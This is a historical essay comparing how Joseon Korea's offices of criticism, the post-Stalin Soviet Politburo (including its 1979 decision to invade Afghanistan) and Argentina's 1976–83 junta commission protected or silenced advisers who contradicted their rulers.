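Yeonsangun quarrelled with the critics from the start. When his father died in the winter of 1494–95, he ordered the Buddhist funeral rites that every earlier king of the dynasty had received. The three offices objected, and some members of the Hongmungwan refused to write the texts for the ceremonies. Yeonsangun told his secretaries to bring him no more protests. He arrested 157 students who had attacked both Buddhism and a minister who supported the rites. He banished three of them and barred 21 others from the higher examinations, but pardoned them all within a year. Wagner (1981), in *Kinship and Power in Yi Korea*, identifies several of these students in later conflicts. Some died in Yeonsangun's purges, and another, Sim Jeong, became a chief organiser of the purge of 1519.

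In 1498 officials were compiling the annals of the previous reign. The drafts of the historian Kim Il-son included a lament by his late teacher, Kim Jong-jik, for an emperor of ancient China. The king, Yeonsangun, took it as an attack on his great-grandfather Sejo, who had seized the throne from a young nephew and had him poisoned. David Kim (2021), in *Royal Joseon Sogyŏksŏ and Pŏpcho*, believes that the king misread the lament, and names five men, including Kim Il-son, whom Yeonsangun executed for slandering earlier kings. The rule against the king reading the drafts had protected Kim Il-son until someone told Yeonsangun what was in them.

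Wagner doubts that the draft was the real cause. He argues that the dead man's pupils were symbolic victims of a reaction against the three offices, whose growing power the king and many high officials considered improper and dangerous. The king punished 18 of the pupils but spared 12 others whom Kim Il-son had named. Wagner thought the more active critics had probably suffered most, but he had not yet checked, so the figures are only weak evidence of an attack on the offices. If he is right, many of the people best placed to protect the critics in 1498 were glad to see them silenced.

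Senior officials became victims themselves in 1504, when Yeonsangun took revenge for his mother, whom his father had deposed as queen. He killed ministers who had agreed to her removal. *An Annotated Translation of Daily Records of King Yeonsangun, Chapter One* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2017) records that two of them, Yi Geuk-gyun and Yi Se-jwa, had helped to arrange the burial of Yeonsangun's father. He also executed Gwon Dal-su, an official who opposed restoring his mother's honours.

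Yeonsangun then dismantled much of what remained of the system. He ended the royal lectures and introduced a tag that warned officials to watch their words. He abolished the Saganwon and the Hongmungwan, leaving a small reading office to do part of the Hongmungwan's work. The Saheonbu survived in reduced form.

The court record also describes Yeonsangun grinding his victims' bones and scattering them to the wind. But officials of the next king compiled that record, and they had good reason to make the man their side had deposed look bad. Kang and colleagues report that modern historians suspect exaggeration, and that much source material was lost because Yeonsangun had also persecuted the historians of his time. The closure of the Hongmungwan is easier to believe than the more lurid punishments, because the new government had to re-establish the office.

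### Did the coup defend remonstrance?

In September 1506, high officials led by Park Won-jong, Seong Hui-an and Yu Sun-jeong deposed Yeonsangun and gave the throne to his teenage half-brother, Jungjong. The Hongmungwan reopened with the coup and remained an important office into the later part of the dynasty.

Some evidence suggests that the coup was meant to defend honest criticism, but there are reasons to doubt it. In 1515 a State Councillor, Jang Sun-son, told Jungjong that Yeonsangun had failed because he suppressed remonstrance. But Jang was trying to save two critics from punishment, so he had a motive to say this. *Participation of Gyun Kwon in the Jungjong-banjeong and his Activities* (Choi 2007) quotes a later chronicle that credits the coup's leaders with loyalty and principle. The chronicle also describes Seong as decisive but unlearned, and Park as rough, violent and short of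 judgement, which makes them unlikely defenders of an office that lectured kings on the classics.

The plotters' concern for their own safety better explains the coup. High officials did not depose Yeonsangun after he executed critics in 1498, but they did so two years after he began killing ministers. The timing alone isn't conclusive, because he closed the Hongmungwan only late in his reign, and a coup to defend it would have come at about the same time. The list of people who gained from the coup is stronger evidence, because it included Yu Ja-gwang, who had helped bring about the 1498 purge. Jo Gwang-jo, the leading critic of the next decade, later complained that Yu had controlled how the list was drawn up.

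The new government rewarded 117 men as principal contributors to the coup. Jin and Song's *A Study on Jeong-Kuk Wonjong Gongsin-Nokgwon* counts another 3,340 names on a secondary roll, including 198 people of the lowest social status. These rolls might be an example of the challenger's offer in Boix and Svolik's model, although they don't show what each man hoped for when he joined.

*Yeonsangun's Geumpyo System*, a column in The Asia Business Daily, instead attributes the coup to anger over the king's land seizures and notes that the execution of scholars had caused no public outcry. High officials rather than crowds removed him, so popular anger probably mattered mainly by making the coup more likely to succeed. The column is weaker evidence than the court record, but its point about the scholars fits the long delay between 1498 and the coup.

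The coup restored independent criticism, whatever the plotters' motives. But it came eight years after Kim Il-son's death, and only once the king had also threatened the people who could have protected the critics.

### The offices after the coup

Jungjong owed his throne to the plotters and had little power of his own. David Kim argues that Jungjong appointed reform-minded Confucians to the three offices to counterbalance the plotters. If so, the restored offices helped a weak king against the people who had crowned him, as well as protecting the court against another tyrant.

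In the spring of 1515, after frost, hail, earthquakes and a report that a hen had turned into a rooster, Jungjong invited officials to tell him what he had done wrong. Two local officials, Pak Sang and Kim Jeong, answered that he should not have put aside his first wife, whose father had been a favourite of Yeonsangun. Their answer implied that the coup was tainted. Three days later, the members of the Saheonbu and the Saganwon demanded that the king jail both men. The State Councillors replied that he could not ask for opinions and then punish people for giving them, but Jungjong exiled the two men.

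That November, Jo Gwang-jo joined the Saganwon as a junior member. Within days he told the king that he could not work with colleagues who had tried to silence criticism, and that the king should dismiss either those colleagues or all the members, including Jo. Jungjong consulted the State Councillors and replaced the members of both offices. The new members disagreed among themselves, so he replaced them again. About a year later, Pak and Kim were free and back in office, and almost none of the officials who had put the security of the state before the right to criticise remained in the bureaucracy.

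Kim Sung-moon uses this episode to challenge Wagner's view, in *The Literati Purges* (1974), that the purges were a conflict between the State Council and the offices of criticism. In 1515 the ministers defended free criticism and the official critics attacked it. Kim Sung-moon sees the division as one of principle, between officials who placed Confucian teaching above the king and those who placed the state first. His account explains this reversal better, but it covers the private interests at stake in 1519 less fully.

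Jo and his allies became very effective. In 1518 they campaigned to close a royal office that conducted Daoist rituals, which they considered improper for a Confucian state. The king gave way after receiving sixty appeals in six months, some from the State Councillors. Jo also persuaded him, over the objections of many senior ministers, to hold a special examination for candidates whom officials had recommended. It brought 28 men into the bureaucracy, and critics could reasonably suspect Jo of recruiting his own supporters.

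Late in 1519 Jo told Jungjong that many of the 117 men on the roll of the 1506 coup had done nothing to deserve their rewards. The king reluctantly agreed to revise the roll, stripping 76 of them of their rights and benefits. Sim Jeong, the former student protester, joined Nam Gon and Hong Gyeong-ju in moving against Jo. About three weeks after Jo's proposal, the king ordered the arrest of Jo and his colleagues at night, without proper legal procedure. Jo died in January 1520 after the king sentenced him to drink poison. David Kim puts the number of scholars executed or exiled at more than 98.

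### Why the elite did not save Jo

The attack on Jo was visible to everyone at court. The critics worked in public, historians recorded the proceedings, and 240 students of the national academy petitioned the king after Jo's arrest. To protect independent advice, an elite must be able to detect tampering, and Joseon came closer to meeting that condition than most autocracies do. Quieter pressure was probably harder to see, and after 1516 officials who privately disagreed with Jo had reason to hide their disagreement.

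The elite's willingness to protect the critics was much less reliable. Wagner's research on families makes it hard to accept that the critics lacked protection because they were social outsiders, as the usual account of the purges might suggest. That account describes a struggle between provincial scholars, whom historians call the *Sarim*, and an entrenched elite of rewarded officials in the capital, the *Hungu*. But six of the eight main victims of 1519 lived in Seoul, as did 19 of the 28 men who passed Jo's special examination. Jo's great-great-grandfather was one of the leading men rewarded for founding the dynasty.

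Wagner also used a genealogy from 1565 that traced one clan through its daughters as well as its sons. It lists 26 of the 28 successful candidates and seven of the eight main victims. It also lists about 70 percent of all men who passed the higher examination during the 75 years of the Sarim's supposed rise, so the overlap partly reflects how broad the genealogy was. The overlap still shows that the critics were well connected. *The Emergence of New Confucian Generations* (2024) likewise criticises the theory of a separate Sarim faction and instead describes a movement of new Confucian generations.

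In Myerson's theory, a ruler's supporters defend the people they count as insiders. The critics of 1519 were insiders by birth, but this did not save them, because the other insiders who could have protected them stood to lose rank and income if Jo succeeded.

The conspirators of 1506 had managed to act together, and the prospect of high reward gave them reason to share the danger. Jo's defenders had no comparable organisation. The three State Councillors had supported his side on the Daoist office a year earlier, but they did not prevent the arrests. The students could petition the king but not threaten to remove him.

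The men who deposed Yeonsangun fared very well at first. Jo then showed that a later government could take back what they had gained. Apart from the anger this caused, it may have made officials less likely to protect critics in future. An official deciding whether to join the next coup would have to consider that someone might strike him off the roll thirteen years later, perhaps at the urging of critics he had helped to save. Jo may well have been right about the false claims on the roll, and an independent adviser should be able to say so. His protectors' past misconduct was among the subjects on which honest advice was most needed, but giving that advice could discourage future protectors.

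A less flattering view of Jo is that the offices had already lost their independence before the king struck. Jo's group had driven out colleagues who disagreed about the limits of criticism and had created a special route into office. On this view, his enemies attacked a rival party as much as a source of honest advice. The two are hard to separate, because the critics needed enough allies in office to make the king listen before they could speak freely. The offices survived the purge, so counting institutions alone would miss what had happened to the people in them.

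### How factions used the offices

By the reign of King Seonjo (1567–1608), men whom later historians call Sarim held both the three offices of criticism and the highest ministries. Song Chan-sik, a historian whom Wagner quotes at length, treats the three offices as one of their main means of gaining and using power. Wagner thinks the whole ruling class had adopted the same Confucian ideology. He rejects the idea that one social group had defeated another, because the descendants of the supposed losers remained prominent. Despite their shared ideology, officials split into Eastern and Western factions during Seonjo's reign.

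The three offices could force a minister to offer his resignation by accusing him, which made them valuable to his rivals. Factions therefore competed over who would staff them, and over a middle-ranking post in the Ministry of Personnel whose holders helped choose the candidates. A critic placed by a faction might still tell the king an unwelcome truth, but the faction could expect him to be harder on its opponents than on its friends, which made this a case of *capture*.

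The factions also fought over the historical record. In 1589 a treason accusation against an Easterner, Jeong Yeo-rip, led to the death or exile of as many as 1,000 members of his faction. Easterners later wrote the annals of the reign, and Westerners produced a revised version after taking power in a coup. Historians still disagree about the case, partly because the two sides' accounts conflict. The ban on royal reading could not have prevented this, since it kept the drafts from the king but left rival officials free to write the final history.

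In the eighteenth century King Yeongjo reformed the selection of those personnel officials, after abuses in appointments to the Hongmungwan. Kim Seong-hui (김, 2023), in *조선 영조 연간 이조낭선(吏曹郞選) 개혁과 홍문관 인사제도*, writes that the system of official criticism was meant to prevent arbitrary rule by any political group as well as by the king. Yeongjo had a good reason to loosen the factions' hold on the system, but weakening their influence over appointments could also give a king more say in choosing his own critics.

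## The Soviet Politburo after Stalin

After Joseph Stalin died in 1953, Soviet leaders could remove their chief by a vote, whereas Joseon's ministers had needed a coup to remove a king. The Politburo (called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966) consisted of a dozen or so senior Communist Party members. It ran the country as a collective leadership whose chief was supposed to be first among equals. Formally, a larger Central Committee of provincial party secretaries, ministers and generals elected both the Politburo and the party's First Secretary. Members of the two bodies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, partly, they said, because he ignored specialists. Fifteen years later, several of the same men sent an army into Afghanistan against the advice of their most senior soldiers.

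### Khrushchev's survival in 1957

When the Presidium met on 18 June 1957, seven of its eleven full members wanted to remove Khrushchev. Their leaders, Vyacheslav Molotov, Georgy Malenkov and Lazar Kaganovich, had all been close to Stalin. They complained that Khrushchev made policy without his colleagues. One of their examples was his public promise in May that the country would match American output of meat, milk and butter per head within a few years. Economists had calculated that this would take until 1975 for meat, but Khrushchev dismissed the calculation in front of his audience after telling them about it.

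Khrushchev had clearly lost the vote, but he replied that only the Central Committee, which had elected him, could dismiss him. His supporters dragged the meeting out for days. Meanwhile Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, had military aircraft fetch committee members from the provinces, many of whom owed their careers to Khrushchev. The full committee met on 22 June, condemned his opponents as an "anti-Party group" and threw the three leaders out of the Presidium.

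Khrushchev's opponents had no credible threat against him, because they had a majority in the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, but not in the Central Committee, which had the power to remove him. His victory left the economists in a weaker position, because the leaders who had cited their forecast were now disgraced. Those leaders had also helped Stalin run his purges, so few party members were likely to miss them. The meat campaign went ahead. In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan province promised to triple its meat deliveries in one year. To meet the target, his officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock and bought meat from neighbouring provinces. Production collapsed the next year, and he killed himself.

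Zhukov soon lost his reward too. Khrushchev dismissed him that October and accused him of weakening the party's control over the army. His dismissal gave later marshals reason to be cautious when they disagreed with the Politburo.

### Khrushchev's removal in 1964

The men who removed Khrushchev in October 1964 secured the Central Committee's support first. Leonid Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny, both senior party secretaries, sounded out its members over several months, and the head of the KGB, the security service, was on their side. They then called Khrushchev back from a holiday on the Black Sea. The Presidium criticised him for two days, and this time he had nobody to appeal to. He agreed to resign, and the Central Committee accepted his resignation on 14 October without debate.

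Khrushchev's colleagues accused him of insulting them, taking decisions alone and repeatedly reorganising the government. Three days later the party newspaper *Pravda*, without naming him, attacked hare-brained schemes, hasty decisions and an unwillingness to learn from science and practical experience. Scientists had good reason to share that last complaint. Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and in 1964 he threatened to break up the Academy of Sciences after its members refused to elect one of Lysenko's allies. Lysenko lost his institute within months of Khrushchev's fall, and geneticists could work openly again.

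Khrushchev's removal did help some honest experts, but it is much less clear that anyone removed him for their sake, since his colleagues had put up with Lysenko for years. His colleagues were more concerned about their own jobs. In 1962 Khrushchev had divided the provincial party committees into separate industrial and agricultural ones, so many secretaries lost half their territory, and party rules adopted in 1961 required regular turnover of officials. The new leaders quickly addressed these complaints from the people who had voted for them, reuniting the committees in November 1964 and dropping the turnover rules in 1966.

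### Three days in March 1979

Afghan communists seized power in April 1978. Their leader, Nur Muhammad Taraki, and his deputy, Hafizullah Amin, executed opponents on a large scale, including members of Parcham, the rival wing of their own party. In March 1979 people in the city of Herat revolted, part of the local army division joined them, and Taraki asked Moscow for troops.

The Wilson Center's *Transcript of CPSU CC Politburo Discussions on Afghanistan* covers the three sessions that followed. On 17 March the Politburo was leaning towards intervention. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, started from the premise that Moscow could under no circumstances lose Afghanistan, and Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, had two plans ready for sending in divisions. But Andrei Kirilenko, who led the discussion in Brezhnev's absence, asked whom the troops would be fighting, and pointed out that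 ordinary Afghans might be among them. The premier, Aleksei Kosygin, thought that Taraki and Amin were hiding the true situation. Amin had assured Gromyko that morning that everything was under control, two or three hours before Moscow heard about the mutiny in Herat.

Kosygin then questioned Taraki by telephone. He asked why an army of 100,000 could not relieve one city, and whether Taraki could raise part of a division from Kabul's 1.2 million people. Taraki wanted Soviet Tajiks in Afghan uniforms to drive the tanks. Almost without realising it, he also admitted that hardly anybody supported his government.

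When Kosygin reported this on 18 March, opinion turned against sending troops. Yuri Andropov, the chairman of the KGB, argued that Afghanistan was not ready for socialism and that the Soviet Union could prevail there only with bayonets, which he called inadmissible. Gromyko listed what the Soviet Union would lose by invading, including détente, the arms-control treaty with the United States and a summit with President Carter. He added that the United Nations Charter would not justify an invasion, because the Afghans were fighting one another rather than a foreign aggressor. Konstantin Chernenko, a close associate of Brezhnev, warned that the world would certainly accuse Moscow of aggression, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Exerpt from Politburo Meeting on Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan*. Ustinov also opposed sending troops. Brezhnev attended on 19 March and approved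 the refusal.

This looks like collective leadership working as its admirers would hope. Members may have changed their minds because they had learned what Brezhnev wanted, since Kirilenko had Chernenko brief him on the night of the 17th. But on the 18th they were still talking about putting their view to him, which would be odd if he had already given his. His absence may have helped, since nobody could simply agree with him. The generals also had a place in these discussions. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, spoke at the meeting on 19 March, although only about training Afghan officers.

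### How the question passed to a few men

In September Amin overthrew Taraki and soon had him killed. Brezhnev had received Taraki in Moscow days before the coup and promised him support. The Kremlin physician Yevgeny Chazov later recalled Brezhnev asking whether other countries could still believe his word.

Aleksandr Lyakhovskiy's *Inside the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan and the Seizure of Kabul* (2007) is the fullest account of the next three months. Lyakhovskiy, a military historian, had served in a Defence Ministry group in Afghanistan and interviewed many of the officers involved. He explains that Brezhnev's illness had left foreign policy to Andropov, Ustinov, Gromyko and Boris Ponomarev, who ran the Central Committee's International Department. Their ministries drafted proposals, the four agreed on a common line, and the Politburo then discussed it. This procedure formally gave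 every agency a hearing, but Lyakhovskiy writes that many leaders tried to find out Brezhnev's opinion in advance and adjusted their own to match.

The leadership sidelined people who knew Afghanistan well. General Ivan Pavlovskiy, a deputy defence minister, had spent two months there and thought the Afghan army could learn to cope with the rebels. After his return, Defence Minister Ustinov kept him waiting about two weeks for a meeting and told him that he had not analysed the situation at all. At the Red Square parade on 7 November, Ustinov shook his hand without speaking. Moscow recalled Aleksandr Puzanov, its ambassador in Kabul for more than seven years, and nobody in the leadership asked what he thought. Ustinov also replaced the chief military adviser. The new ambassador and adviser had only weeks to learn about the country before the invasion.

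The two main sources of information, the KGB and the army, also disagreed. Far Outliers' *Soviet Reluctance to Invade Afghanistan, 1979* (2015) describes how the KGB came to favour intervention and wanted to replace Amin with its own man, the Parcham leader Babrak Karmal. The army was prepared to live with Amin because it wanted to keep the loyalty of Afghan officers, many of whom had trained in the Soviet Union. Personal dislikes and a rivalry between the KGB and military intelligence made the disagreement worse.

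The KGB was a poor judge in this dispute. It was assessing the danger from Amin while preparing his successor. Andropov had also promised to keep Taraki safe and failed, so he had a mistake to make up for. The main charge against Amin was that he was turning to the West and perhaps working for the CIA. Amin had admitted to "playing" with the agency for money while studying in America, and Lyakhovskiy leaves open whether his involvement went further. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA at the time, told a 1995 conference that Afghanistan had not been a priority for the agency. Marshall Shulman, a former State Department adviser, suggested more plausibly that Amin wanted room for manoeuvre and that Moscow could have mistaken this for betrayal. Documents posted by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the Soviet leaders' real fear was that Amin would go over to the Americans.

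At the end of October the group of four still advised working with Amin, arguing that he depended on Soviet aid. In early December Andropov wrote to Brezhnev that the situation was critical. He proposed removing Amin with forces already in Afghanistan and placing more troops near the border in case something went wrong.

On 8 December Brezhnev met Andropov, Ustinov, Gromyko and Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist. Andropov and Ustinov could argue that the CIA was trying to create a new Ottoman Empire that would include the southern Soviet republics, that American missiles in Afghanistan could threaten the space centre at Baikonur, and that Afghan uranium could end up in Pakistani bombs. Nobody outside the group had a chance to question these claims. The group settled on two options, which were to have the KGB remove Amin by itself or with the army's help.

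### The General Staff's objections

On 10 December Ustinov told Ogarkov to prepare 75,000 to 80,000 men. Ogarkov answered that a force that size could not stabilise the country and that the plan was reckless. Ustinov asked whether Ogarkov intended to teach the Politburo, and told him to follow orders.

Kosygin rang Ogarkov the next day, learned that he opposed the operation, and asked him to talk Ustinov out of it. When Ogarkov tried again, Ustinov shouted at him and accused him of intrigue. Later that day Brezhnev's office called him in. Ogarkov told the small group there that Afghans had always resisted foreign soldiers, that the problem needed a political solution, and that an invasion would set "all of eastern Islam" against the Soviet Union. Andropov interrupted, saying they had invited him to take down instructions, not to hear his opinion. Gromyko, Chernenko, Suslov, Ustinov and Kirilenko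 sided with Andropov, and then Brezhnev did too. An earlier version, *Alexander Lyakhovskiy's Account of the Decision of the CC CPSU*, dates this meeting to 10 December and names fewer people.

Ogarkov then wrote a report arguing against intervention. His deputies Sergei Akhromeyev and Valentin Varennikov also signed it, and the three took it to Ustinov. According to Varennikov, the minister read it slowly, signed the first page and handed it back, saying that Ogarkov could keep it for the prosecutor and that the decision had already been made.

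Another warning came on 12 December, when Ustinov asked General Vasily Zaplatin, an adviser to the Afghan army, to comment on a KGB telegram that described a country close to collapse. Zaplatin refused to endorse it because he knew the KGB's sources and didn't trust them. Ustinov replied that the KGB's people were answering for their assessment with their heads. When Zaplatin asked for the information to be rechecked, he was told it was too late.

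Most of this evidence comes from officers' memories, written down after the war had gone wrong, when they had every reason to show that they had seen it coming. In Gromyko's memoirs, Ogarkov objected much more weakly, warning that parts of the Afghan army might resist. Ogarkov had also joined Andropov on 4 December in proposing to send about 500 soldiers to Kabul in uniforms that hid their nationality, so he was not against every use of force. But a document from the time supports the claim that the army and the KGB saw things differently. On 5 November Ustinov himself had informed the Central Committee that the Afghan army, despite low morale, had gone on the attack and regained the initiative. The officers probably did object to a large invasion, but their objections may have been less eloquent than they later remembered.

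### The decision of 12 December

The resolution of 12 December fills one handwritten page. In the translation in the Bukovsky Archive's *Situation in “A”* (2016), it approves "suggestions and measures put forward by Comrades Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko" and lets them make minor changes as they go. It mentions neither Afghanistan nor troops. The attendance list has Brezhnev in the chair and ten others, including Ponomarev but not Kosygin.

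Historians don't agree on what happened that day. The National Security Archive (2012) describes a meeting that formally approved a decision made several days earlier, after which someone carried the only copy of the resolution from member to member for signature. Lyakhovskiy reports a version in which the full Politburo never met. Ponomarev, who was supposedly present, said nobody had asked his advice and that Gromyko later admitted the decision had been made behind the scenes. Lyakhovskiy also suggests that the resolution may have covered only Amin's removal, and that the order to invade may have been given orally after the KGB's own attempts to remove him failed.

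Andropov remembered the decision differently. In a March 1983 Politburo discussion, included in Bukovsky Archive's *Withdrawal from Afghanistan* (2016), he reminded his colleagues how "arduously and cautiously" they had decided the question, and said that Brezhnev had insisted on a roll-call vote. Gromyko also called the decision collective and unanimous. Both men had an interest in sharing the blame for a war they had promoted, but Andropov was speaking to people who had been there and could have contradicted him. The accounts may both be true if Brezhnev insisted that every member put his name to a decision that four or five had already taken, since Andropov could then honestly recall a vote even though some members had not been consulted.

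On 27 December Soviet forces stormed Amin's palace and killed him. In June 1980 the Central Committee approved the intervention unanimously. The war lasted nine years. According to Gregory's *Lenin's Brain*, 620,000 Soviet troops served in it and almost 15,000 of them died.

### Why no one defended the officers

Lyakhovskiy's explanation is that everyone was afraid of losing his post if he disagreed with the General Secretary, as the First Secretary had been called since 1966. Brezhnev had indeed eased out colleagues over the years, including Podgorny, who had plotted with him against Khrushchev in 1964. But by 1979 Brezhnev was too ill to dominate anyone, and the men around him ran the army, the KGB and the foreign ministry. They could have removed him more easily than their predecessors had removed Khrushchev.

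Chazov wrote that leaders outside Brezhnev's inner group were content with an impotent chief because their own positions were safe. The settlement of 1964 had given senior officials the job security they most wanted. A member who took up Ogarkov's case would have risked that security over what must have seemed a small matter at the time, since Ustinov expected the war to last three or four months.

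The officers also had no ally in the Politburo. Ustinov, the only representative of the armed forces there, had made his career in the arms industry and was the one silencing them. Any other member who spoke up for the General Staff would have been interfering in a colleague's department. When Andropov snapped at Ogarkov that politics was the party's business, he was invoking a rule that every member accepted and that Khrushchev had enforced against Zhukov, who had saved him from removal. In Myerson's terms, the soldiers were outsiders whom the leaders could safely ignore.

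Some Politburo members may not have known about the General Staff's report, but that would only partly excuse their failure to defend it. Chazov points out that hundreds of Soviet representatives in Afghanistan had been sending reports to Moscow, and that Central Committee members regularly received information about the country. Most Politburo members had also heard the case against invasion in March, and several had made it themselves.

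Kosygin is the most telling example because he agreed with the officers and knew what they thought. Instead of opposing Ustinov and Andropov himself, he asked Ogarkov, who had no vote, to do it. He was seriously ill by then, and illness may fully explain his absence on 12 December. But his conduct also looks like free riding when the stakes are high, because the premier let a subordinate take the risk.

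The officers' later careers can't have encouraged anyone to follow Ogarkov's example. Akhromeyev, who had stayed silent when Ogarkov first argued with Ustinov in front of his deputies, became the minister's most trusted officer, a marshal in 1983 and chief of the General Staff in 1984. Pavlovskiy went into retirement. Lyakhovskiy counts Ogarkov's transfer to a lesser command as a punishment too, but the transfer came almost five years after the invasion and may have had other causes.

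### Do leaders who answer to elites start fewer wars?

One bad decision is weak evidence about collective leadership in general. The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared many autocracies in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). She sorted them by whether other insiders can hold the leader to account, and by whether those insiders are civilians or soldiers. She calls a regime a *machine* if a civilian leader answers to an elite, and a *junta* if military officers can restrain their leader. Personalist rulers are *bosses* if they are civilians and *strongmen* if they come from the military. Her data pair each state with every possible opponent in each year from 1946 to 1999, and record whether the first began a militarised dispute with the second.

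Weeks expected machines to be the most careful, because their leaders risk removal after a failed adventure by people who tend to be sceptical of force. Junta leaders can also be punished, but by officers, who are readier to see force as a solution. Argentina's junta, which went to war over the Falklands in 1982, is an example. Personalist rulers face no group that can punish them, and men who win absolute power often like using violence. The results largely matched these expectations. Machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, but the other types were.

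Her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) extends the argument to the outcomes of wars. Personalist rulers lose a larger share of the wars they start and can survive all but the most serious defeats, while leaders who answer to an elite are more likely to lose office when they fail. A contributor to a roundtable on the book at ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, concluded that the United States need not democratise the whole world to have peace, since a civilian dictator under elite constraint can be a peaceful neighbour.

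States with dangerous borders may be more likely both to fall under military rule and to fight, in which case wars attributed to military rule would be due to location. This problem affects the gap between juntas and machines more than the gap between machines and personalist rulers. A low rate of war also does not show that anybody listened to advisers, since a timid elite could produce the same rate as a well-informed one.

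The Soviet Union after Stalin was a "machine" in Weeks's typology, and in March 1979 it behaved as Weeks would predict. Khrushchev's removal also fits, since his colleagues held foreign gambles such as the Cuban missile crisis against him. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 is harder to square with the theory, though the theory describes a tendency across many countries, so one exception can't refute it. The aftermath is more awkward, because the elite was supposed to punish reckless leaders. Instead, Brezhnev stayed in office until he died in 1982, with the war going badly, and the elite replaced him with Andropov, who had done most to bring the war about.

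Soldiers counselled restraint and civilians overruled them, which is also the reverse of what Weeks's argument suggests. Weeks could reply that she is writing about officers who govern, and that a general staff that has no share of power and will have to do the fighting has different incentives. That seems right, but it means that knowing which profession dominates a regime is not enough to predict who inside it will advise more caution.

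### Leaders who fear their own bureaucracies

Tyler Jost, another political scientist, focuses more on how information reaches the leader. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), he argues that leaders face a trade-off between good information and political security. The best advice comes from what he calls integrated institutions, in which the foreign ministry, the army and the intelligence services all take part and can see and criticise one another's work, so they have a good chance of catching false claims. But agencies that meet regularly and share what they know can also embarrass the leader or combine against him. A leader who fears this can keep the agencies in silos, where each reports upwards without seeing what the others say, or shut them out of his decisions. Either choice makes him more secure politically but also makes foreign policy blunders more likely.

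Jost tests this with a new cross-national data set on national security institutions and detailed studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. The case studies can show whether the missing information existed. When Mao's China lashed out at the Soviet Union, Jost writes, its diplomats privately doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe. Pakistani diplomats knew that the world was unlikely to tolerate an incursion into Indian-held Kashmir. In both cases, institutions kept that knowledge from reaching the leader. The statistics alone would be less convincing, because a leader who is set on a war may close off debate for that reason, so that the war explains the institutions.

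Much of what happened in Moscow matches what Jost's book describes. The KGB and the army gave different accounts, and after October there was no forum where a wide group could compare them. Leonid Shebarshin, a former head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, said that secrecy had prevented any critical analysis of the situation in Afghanistan. The National Security Archive's account of the 1995 conference concludes that Soviet intelligence exaggerated both the danger of American interference and the ease of changing the regime. Zaplatin or Puzanov might have caught errors of this kind.

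Jost's argument that leaders weaken their advisory systems because they fear the bureaucracy fits this case less well. Brezhnev had reason to fear it, since he had overthrown his predecessor with the KGB's help, but there is little sign that fear drove the narrowing of advice in 1979. He was ill, he trusted Andropov, and three powerful ministers had taken over the work. They headed the bureaucracies that Jost's leader is supposed to keep at a distance, and they shut out their own subordinates and one another's critics. Collective leadership made this easier, since each member deferred to the others' departments and expected the same in return.

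Missing information doesn't fully explain the decision to invade. If Lyakhovskiy's account of the meeting in Brezhnev's office is right, the chief of the General Staff directly told Brezhnev what the invasion would lead to, and Brezhnev heard him out and then said that they should support Andropov.

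## Argentina's Legislative Advisory Commission, 1976–1983

The Legislative Advisory Commission of Argentina's last military dictatorship consisted of nine officers whose commanders could replace them at any time. It handled almost every bill the regime considered and left 36 metres of shelved files, whereas historians of the Soviet decision on Afghanistan depend largely on later recollections. Bonvecchi and Simison (2017), in *Una dictadura sin centro* ("A dictatorship without a centre"), used the files to show that the Commission changed or stopped a large share of the president's legislation. This is unusually good evidence that a balance among factions can protect people who contradict a ruler, although the officers represented the factions and were not outside experts.

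### A junta designed to prevent a strongman

On 24 March 1976 the commanders of the army, navy and air force, Jorge Videla, Emilio Massera and Orlando Agosti, seized power. Their founding acts of that day, reproduced in the Junta Militar's *Documentos básicos*, dissolved Congress, removed the Supreme Court judges and suspended political parties. Videla became president.

Argentina's previous dictatorship had begun in 1966 under a single general, Juan Carlos Onganía. His fellow officers had to overthrow him and then his successor before a third general took control. The constitutional lawyer Perez Guilhou concluded in *El nuevo orden jurídico político instaurado el 24 de marzo de 1976*, written about four months after the 1976 coup, that the armed forces wanted to avoid another leader like Onganía or Chile's Augusto Pinochet.

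The three commanders therefore formed a junta with equal votes and made it the supreme authority of the state. Two commanders could outvote the third, but the junta could not meet unless all three services were present. The three had to be unanimous to appoint or remove a president or to change the regime's basic rules. Each service received a third of the ministries. The army took half the provincial governorships, and the navy and air force shared the rest. The president ran the government from day to day, but only the junta could declare war.

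### How a bill became law

The president could not legislate by decree. Ministries and the high commands of the three services could propose bills, and every bill had to go to the Commission. Each service appointed three of the Commission's nine members, and the chairmanship rotated every year. The eight members other than the chairman each led a subcommittee on subjects such as education or energy and communications. Mid-ranking officers from all three services staffed the subcommittees, and each service had a majority in about a third of them.

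The Commission first decided whether a bill was of "significant importance". If not, the president could sign it at once. Otherwise, a subcommittee had 20 days to study it, or 30 for the budget and other complicated bills. The full Commission then voted by majority on whether to recommend approval, amendment or rejection, and had at least 30 days from the bill's arrival to do so. Perez Guilhou puts the longer limit for difficult bills at 50 days, while Bonvecchi and Simison put it at 40. A service that disagreed could have a bill sent back for another report.

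If the president accepted the recommendation, he signed the bill in that form; otherwise, the junta decided. Perez Guilhou saw that this last step made the Commission much more than an advisory body, because a president who disliked its advice had to appeal to the three commanders. They would probably prefer an opinion representing all three services to that of a president who came from one.

The Commission could also summon ministers to explain themselves. It could object to what the government was doing, but because it could not propose bills, it had no formal way to make the government deal with a neglected problem.

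### Why replaceable officers could disagree

The president had no control over the navy's and air force's delegates, who held six of the nine seats. Each commander had far more power over his own three delegates, since no rule protected them from dismissal. Bonvecchi and Simison argue that using this power could still be dangerous, because each service was divided into factions and the seats on the Commission helped accommodate those factions.

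Suppose an army commander supports the economy minister, but one of the army's delegates keeps voting against the minister's bills. The commander can replace the delegate that afternoon. But the delegate belongs to a group of officers who dislike the minister's policies, and some of them command troops. If he were replaced, these officers would lose their say over legislation and might conclude that the commander intended to push them aside. The commander may decide that winning a vote on a tariff bill is not worth a quarrel inside the army.

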